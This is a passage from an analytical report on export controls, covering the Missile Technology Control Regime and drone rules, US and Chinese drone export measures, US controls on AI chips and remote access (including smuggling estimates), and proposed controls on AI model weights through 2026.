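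He accepts that the MTCR worked well for many years. The United States and its allies led in the technology, they could focus on specific problems such as the spread of Scuds, and a ballistic missile programme was a good sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons. But armed forces everywhere now want accurate missiles with conventional warheads, and Iran and North Korea, which the regime was meant to hold back, are supplying Russia.

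For close allies, Karako would replace the strong presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval, for missiles as well as drones. He would also let the United States help allies build factories, for example to make Tomahawk cruise missiles or hypersonic weapons in Japan and Australia. He would keep the MTCR's control list and the partners' practice of respecting each other's refusals, and use both against rivals. A president could make the change without Congress. A bill in Congress would make the same change for NATO members, other formal allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

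One of Karako's better examples is missile defence. An interceptor's booster could in principle power an offensive missile, so a strict reading of the rules once prevented Israel from selling its Arrow 3 system abroad. Yet interceptors cost far more than the attack missiles a buyer could get elsewhere. Germany is now buying Arrow 3. Karako also cites Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, who said MTCR restrictions had slowed the sharing of military technology among Australia, Britain and the United States.

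Karako's most ambitious argument is that arming allies with conventional missiles would help prevent nuclear proliferation. An ally that cannot deter an attack with conventional weapons may start to think about nuclear ones. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Abe Shinzo, the former Japanese prime minister, suggested that Japan might need to consider nuclear sharing with the United States. The argument is plausible for Japan and South Korea, which face nuclear-armed neighbours. It gives no reason to relax the rules for buyers in the Gulf, and Karako limits his proposal to close allies.

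His history is less convincing. He argues that demand eventually defeats such limits, citing the range limits on South Korea's missiles, which rose from 180 km in 1979 to 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012 before Washington dropped them in 2021. But these limits restrained a rich and technically capable country for more than four decades. He also blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish drones instead of American ones in February 2022. By then the United States had been exempting slow drones from the presumption for a year and a half, and Ukraine had started buying TB2s before the exemption began.

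### The arms control objections

Alberque and Wright warned in December 2021 that unilateral reinterpretations were probably the start of a broader move away from the presumption of denial, which they consider the core of the regime. American policy has since moved twice in that direction.

They value the presumption partly for its effect on countries outside the regime. An agreed standard means that any government that sells or seeks a large missile attracts scrutiny and has to explain itself. They also credit the MTCR with helping to end several programmes, including Libya's Category I missile programme.

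They share much of Karako's diagnosis, though, and concede that a determined state will probably get missiles eventually. Three countries had cruise missiles in 1987. By 2021, 23 countries and one armed group had them. But they would respond by strengthening the common rules, with a permanent secretariat, limits on some drones that can launch missiles, and a code of conduct for using them. They gave even modest reforms a low chance of success. Two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow partner in the regime.

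A further objection is that a presumption of approval for American allies would greatly strengthen the case that the MTCR is unfair. Critics have long called the regime a cartel that keeps technology from poorer countries, even though its guidelines, at least on paper, treat partners no better than anyone else. Brockmann and colleagues report that the American reinterpretation of the drone rules added to the controversy over the regime's legitimacy.

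It could also undermine the parts of the regime that Karako wants to keep. Partners respect each other's refusals voluntarily. India and Switzerland are partners but not formal American allies, and they would have less reason to refuse a sale for Washington's sake if Washington freely sold the same class of weapon to its friends.

### The commercial drone rule of August 2026

The next American change, on 13 August 2026, concerned much smaller aircraft. BIS raised the minimum flight endurance for its national security controls on commercial drones from 30 minutes to three hours. It also dropped a second test, based on how well a drone handled gusts of wind. According to the law firm Steptoe, the old controls had covered most commercially available drones. Exporters can send drones below the new limit to most countries without a licence.

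BIS argued that the old limit had become ineffective and burdened American companies. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), another law firm's briefing, summarises the agency's reasons: most commercial drones could already fly for more than 30 minutes, universities openly taught the know-how for flights of an hour or more, and open-source communities shared it.

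The foreign availability argument is stronger for small drones that fly for 40 minutes than for large drones, because buyers can get similar small drones almost anywhere. An American refusal to sell a large drone still denies the buyer something.

BIS kept several other limits:

- Any drone that can fly at least 300 km remains under missile technology controls, whatever its payload.
- The same controls apply to drones that can spray more than 20 litres, the type that MTCR partners were considering in 2003.
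- Drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment stay under the stricter national security controls, even if they can fly only briefly.
- Exporters need a licence to supply military users in countries including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

The 300 km limit will often matter more than the new endurance limit. A drone that averages more than 100 km/h covers 300 km in less than three hours, so it can come under missile controls even if its endurance is below the new limit. BIS kept the rule on cameras and sensors because it feared adversaries would buy cheap drones and remove the expensive parts.

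On the same day, the president imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and drone parts. American manufacturers relied heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries, and the government considered this a security risk. It was making drones easier to export while trying to reduce the country's need for imported ones, many of them Chinese.

### China's controls

On 5 August 2026 China announced tighter controls of its own, effective immediately. Exports to the United States of drones, key components and related technology on its control list would face strict case-by-case review, with no access to simplified licensing. The Express Tribune's *China to tighten export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (2026) notes that American regulators had recently given tentative approval to a ban on importing certain foreign-made drones. China imposed several other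 countermeasures at the same time and threatened more if Washington imposed further restrictions.

The second set of Chinese controls is not aimed at any one country. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that since 18 November exporters have needed a licence for certain drones and unmanned airships, their engines, specially designed autopilots and some related technology. The commerce ministry said the items have both civilian and military uses and cited national security and non-proliferation as its reasons.

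Russia may be the country most affected. Some of the listed engines go into the Shahed drones that Russia now assembles at a plant in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The rules also cover certain radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors. Russia has few good alternatives to Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with unpublished data, reported that Russia was getting nearly 90 per cent of its sanctioned critical components and technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

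Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China for the controls but said they still did not cover some critical parts of Russian drones. Ukraine had given Beijing details of the components and the Chinese firms that make them, and he hoped for strict enforcement. But China has announced a licence requirement, not a ban, and the commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. If officials routinely approve shipments to Russian factories, the new rules will add paperwork but do little to reduce the supply of parts.

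China can put pressure on both the United States and Russia because so many drone manufacturers depend on its parts. Canada had similar power over the TB2 until Turkey developed its own targeting camera. Chinese restrictions may push customers to make their own parts, and the American tariffs are already meant to encourage this. Motors and batteries are simpler than a targeting camera, but making them in large numbers at Chinese prices could take much longer than developing the camera did.

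SIPRI argues that controls of this kind erode the trust governments need to agree on common controls. The regimes' lists apply to all destinations and rest on agreed security reasons, but the United States has used export controls to bargain in trade talks, and China has used them to retaliate. China's controls now also go far beyond the regimes' lists.

### What the MTCR still restrains

The MTCR's rules on ballistic and cruise missiles are mostly intact. The September 2025 decision does not appear to cover missiles, and the January 2025 memorandum kept the presumption against exporting large ones. The outright ban on exporting Category I factories also remains.

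The partners also still control the missile components, materials and technology on the regime's list. The list has influence well beyond the 35 partners. The EU uses it in its common export controls, and Alberque and Wright note that it forms the basis for stricter missile controls under UN Security Council resolutions. The partners formally recognise four countries (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia) as adherents, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

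Even the rule on large drones survives in the text, and the other partners can keep refusing such sales.

Drones and missiles, however, are getting harder to tell apart. Better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, and no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones. The MTCR's definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle includes cruise missiles. Without a speed limit to separate the two, American officials will have to decide case by case whether a fast one-way drone is an aircraft or a missile.

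## Controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Officials would refuse these licences by default.

The limit on data exchange, 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), came from how developers train large models. They split the work among thousands of chips that constantly swap partial results, and chips with slow links waste time waiting for each other. BIS evidently expected a fast chip with slow links to be poorly suited to training.

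Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had two products above both limits, the A100 and the H100. Within about a month it had a substitute for the Chinese market, the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s, followed in 2023. Both substitutes did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, and Chinese engineers adapted to the slower links. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

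### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and began judging chips by two other measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

The multiplication corrects for precision. A chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so its quoted speed depends on which the manufacturer chooses. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. BIS uses the highest TPP at any precision and ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which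 many of the numbers are zero.

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer link many smaller chips and lose little computing power. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. A small chip could have a similar density despite its modest TPP.

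| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed for China, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which can demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | The same |

Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, to fall outside every line of this table. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. The last line of the table also covers any chip with a TPP above 1,600 and a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 is below that density because Nvidia used a chip as large as the H100's and disabled much of it. The disabled part adds nothing to TPP but still counts towards the area, so the density is 2,368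 ÷ 814, or 2.9. With the same TPP, a chip smaller than 740 mm² would have needed a licence.

The H20 was better than that percentage suggests, because BIS had set no limit on memory. A language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than the H100 and kept the full 900 GB/s links. This made it a good chip for running finished models, though it was weak for training them from scratch. Running models became a larger part of AI development after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models write long chains of working before they answer, and developers improve them by having them attempt huge numbers of problems.

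| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
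| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Case by case from January 2026 |

All three versions for China were legal, and each performed well on whatever the rule then in force did not restrict. BIS could respond only after it saw each chip, so it responded about a year or more after Chinese customers had started buying.

The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to more than 40 additional countries, mostly ones from which chips might be passed on to China. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted the chips delivered.

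### How far the American rules reach

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server can travel from an Asian factory to an Asian customer without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such a shipment under American law if the chip is a controlled type, depends on American technology or machinery, and is going to a destination the rule covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, issued in January 2025, extended this rule worldwide. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS later removed most of that package but kept the worldwide reach. A controlled chip can therefore remain subject to American rules after several changes of owner, even in a country to which Nvidia could have sold it without a licence.

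Washington cannot control chips that a country makes without American help, so it has also tried to keep China from acquiring the machines needed to make comparable ones. For this it depends on the Netherlands and Japan. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can produce fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, though this takes longer and ruins more chips. The Dutch have required export licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines since September 2023, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

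Both governments announced their rules months in advance, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up on chipmaking machines. China was ASML's largest market in 2024. Those purchases give China more capacity to make chips by slower methods, but they don't include extreme ultraviolet machines.

No international regime lists AI chips by TPP, for the same reasons that kept the October 2022 controls out of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States also needed a common list less for chips than for chipmaking machines, because American companies designed nearly all the best chips. Some governments have helped in other ways. Malaysia, for example, began requiring permits in July 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. But no other government helped set the American thresholds, and none has a formal say when Washington changes them.

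### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

By 2024 American officials worried that data centres outside China, which were buying large numbers of chips, might pass them on or rent them out. They first tried to identify trustworthy operators. Under a rule that took effect in October 2024, a foreign data centre that passed a government review could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure".

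In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost nothing. The large group in between included India, Israel, Poland and Singapore. Each country in it was limited to 790 million TPP over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though approved operators could exceed the limit. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models.

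The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and several allied governments protested, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The withdrawn policy was unpopular, but the problem it addressed remained. For the next 18 months, a company could ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence unless it had reason to know that they would end up with a forbidden user. The administration negotiated some large sales individually, including to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but had no general rule on who could use chips in other countries.

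### The H20, the H200 and a change in the default answer

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its links to other chips, which the 2023 limits had left out. Nvidia said the decision would cost it up to $5.5 billion. Three months later the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

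By then Chinese regulators were also discouraging companies from buying the H20, and had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It left the H200 on the control list and changed officials' default answer from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the sale met these conditions:

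- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s.
- It was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.
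- The buyer screens the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

BIS fitted the technical limits to existing products. The H200 is well inside them, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s, is barely inside. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, is far outside. Because a chip must already be on sale to qualify, Nvidia can't design another special product for China just below the limits, as it had done three times. The cap on shipments is new for sales to China, where earlier rules limited a chip's performance but not how many a customer could buy. The cap is loose, however, for a chip that sold well in America.

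Even with these conditions, the rule opened the Chinese market to a chip with almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 100 more licence applications a year.

The rule was also, oddly, stricter when a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre outside China. Officials would still presume against those sales, but would review sales for data centres in China case by case. One practical reason is that chips exported from the United States can go through the laboratory, and the government could collect its share through Trump's 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they arrived there.

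The main argument for selling AI chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) stated the general principle that "the world's AI infrastructure" should be built on American technology. The argument is strongest if Chinese chipmakers are short of customers. If they are already selling everything they can make, American chips add to China's total supply and do little to slow its industry. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for domestic chips, as it did in 2025.

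### November 2026: control over who uses a chip

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent remote access to one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces the legality of this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. That opinion made sense when officials were mainly worried about hardware leaving the country.

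Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, used this gap to rent Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of the servers. American investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on rented chips during that scandal, though officials had been arguing about it for months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but the government is collecting comments and may still revise it. BIS released the text on 16 November and published it on 19 November. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

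The control on remote access applies worldwide. Five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) also face a separate licence requirement for the chips themselves, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk that chips will be passed on from there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Some early reports confused the two provisions. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, for example, had a subheading about blocking remote access in five countries. BIS also restored the licence requirements for the countries it had covered before the diffusion rule.

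Under the control on remote access, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) in total, at one site or across sites that operate as a single system. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had about 32 million TPP, so a Chinese company could not legally rent a similar cluster without a licence. It could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a large model but adequate for running one.

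The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, which is fair because BIS's own published opinions had allowed renting.

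Officials will review applications under this new control case by case, without a presumption of denial, so one administration could reject nearly all of them and another could routinely approve them under the same text. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but the chips that run them can also train language models, and a data centre operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is doing.

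Data centres in the United States are another gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The new control covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to a chip that stays in the United States. Congress has been considering bills on remote access that could reach further.

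BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A factory that makes advanced chips has to presume that a design is a restricted AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise. Designers based in countries subject to licence requirements, or with parent companies there, now have fewer ways to show this. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system.

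The administration was divided over these controls. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its publication. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. If McGuire is right, the administration relaxed one chip rule in January and tightened another in November partly because different departments prevailed each time.

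China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, banks put loans for related projects on hold, and data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. This caution has lasted two weeks and may not continue once companies know how BIS will treat their applications.

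### How many restricted chips reached China

Estimates of smuggling vary widely and measure different things. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It had to rely on public reports, which cover only the smuggling that someone discovered.

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, gave a much larger figure in November 2026: more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting products such as the H20 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The industry uses gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, to compare data centres that contain different chips. SemiAnalysis took the figure from a commercial model it uses to track the production and destination of AI chips. The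 firm says it has consistently found more chips leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 GW into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, so 1.5 GW would run about 1.2 million of them. For the newer B200, the total would be closer to 840,000. Counting the power used for cooling would lower both estimates.

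SemiAnalysis does not publish its private data, but Nanos and colleagues present some public evidence. China's customs agency reports 75 times as much server equipment imported from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

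This shows that a lot of equipment takes an indirect route, which can be legal. The same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers shipped indirectly are AI servers, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. They estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

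The price evidence is fairly strong, but it supports only part of the headline figure of 1.5 GW. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight B200s and drew about 14 kilowatts, together they would draw about 0.4 GW, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and data that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States. Some of that trade could be legal, since the January 2026 rule requires licensed H200s to be shipped from there.

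| Source | What it estimates | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 GW |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspected AI servers visible in trade statistics, 2026 | At least about $11 billion |
| Grunewald | Smuggled and remotely used chips as a share of China's AI compute | Almost half |

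Grunewald's estimate is the most useful for judging the controls because it compares what Chinese developers get through smuggling and renting with everything else they have. Smuggling broke the rules, but renting generally did not until November 2026. If he is right, stricter enforcement of the old rules could have removed only part of the half that came from smuggling and renting, and the new rule matters a great deal.

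Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had less reason than almost anyone to exaggerate the smuggling, so his admission largely settles whether it happens, but he did not estimate how much there is.

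His defence of the company was narrower. In his written statement he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. This claim covers only what Nvidia believed, so a company that asks its customers few questions could make it truthfully. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres and getting the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look inside some boxes. But he maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

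Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate its chips, and has created compliance posts and a board committee on export controls. Intermediaries besides Megaspeed are probably involved. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast with the Asia bureau chief of The Information, refers to a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures that suggests this.

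### China's own chips

The leading Chinese AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, around four-fifths of an H100's, so China's main difficulty is making enough chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make several times as many.

Part of the disagreement was over how to count foreign components. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, despite American rules. Huawei could keep assembling chips from that stockpile for some time, so its early output is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Those factories lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and China has also been short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which the United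 States restricted in December 2024.

McGuire compared total computing power instead of numbers of chips. In December 2025 he estimated that the chips Huawei made that year would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and forecast that the share would fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei was improving, but Nvidia was improving faster and making far more chips. McGuire wants strict controls, and his forecast left out other Chinese chipmakers, though none was as large as Huawei. Even if his 2025 estimate was substantially wrong, Nvidia would still be well ahead.

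The equipment controls probably account for much of this. China could design a competitive chip within a few years, but it has been trying to build advanced lithography machines for much longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

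### The compute gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, compiled public records of about 500 large AI computing clusters and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. The records covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies had reason not to publicise clusters that used restricted chips. The survey also counted clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia counted as Malaysian even if its customers were Chinese. Both problems make China's developers appear to have had less computing power than they did, though probably not by enough to close a gap of five to one.

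Export controls are only one cause of the gap, because American technology companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in computing and AI over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would have had less compute than their American rivals even without controls.

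But the leading Chinese developers say they are held back by a lack of chips rather than money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding. According to Leong's podcast, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still had more money than they could spend on compute in December 2026. Chinese companies have also rented chips thousands of kilometres away and bought smuggled ones without the manufacturer's support, which they would have had little reason to do if they could easily get what they needed at home.

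The controls have therefore deprived Chinese developers of a substantial amount of compute, even if the leaks are as large as Grunewald and SemiAnalysis believe. The amount is very uncertain because nobody knows how many chips those companies would have bought in an open market. Until November 2026, the loss was smaller than it could have been, because the US government left renting chips legal for four years and spent part of that time deciding whether to allow direct sales of better chips to China.

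## Controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, was the first American export control to list a trained model's weights as an item that needs a licence. In June 2026 officials tried to restrict two advanced models under older rules, but gave up after 18 days.

### What the diffusion rule would have controlled

The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. BIS used computation as a proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

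Developers commonly estimate training computation as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the limit. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to leading closed models. V3 was exempt because its weights were public, but the control would not have covered a closed model built the same way either.

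No company could send the weights of a model above the limit to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Elsewhere, companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured ally could store the weights without a licence, but only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, buildings, staff and suppliers, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. Anyone else needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some closed models trained abroad.

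A foreign company could also train a model on rented American chips and export only the weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes how BIS used the weight control to close this gap by presuming that some cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a model. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS also told American cloud providers to watch for foreign companies that ordered an advanced model through an American subsidiary.

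The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified its control on model weights with an American intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, advanced models could support military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist in mass surveillance.

These concerns apply to open-weight models too, but BIS exempted those models because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", a phrase quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had advised the government in an earlier report to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. NTIA considered the best closed models a good guide to what open ones would soon be able to do. The exemption also had little effect at the time, since even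 Llama 3.1 was well below the limit.

The LessWrong essay objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the control. This is a serious weakness only if open models are nearly as good as closed ones, because a control on closed weights protects only the lead that closed models have over open ones.

### What remained after the withdrawal

GAO, Congress's auditor, said in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect a year after BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department had argued that the press release only began the repeal process. GAO replied that a blanket promise not to enforce the rule had already changed companies' obligations, so the department should have submitted the promise to Congress for review.

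BIS still had its catch-all controls, and on the day it dropped the diffusion rule, it warned companies that these could apply to training AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). An exporter could need a licence if it knew that its chips or services would help train a model for certain military or weapons purposes. The diffusion rule, by contrast, had covered the most advanced closed weights regardless of how the customer planned to use them.

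### When existing control lists cover AI

The multilateral regimes do not list general-purpose AI models, so officials have to fit them into older categories. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that algorithms, training data and models can be controlled as software or as technology, each of which has its own test.

Software needs a licence if a control list specifically describes it, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Technology means information, such as plans, formulae or models, that is necessary for developing, producing or using a product. Such information needs a licence only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that made governments control the item.

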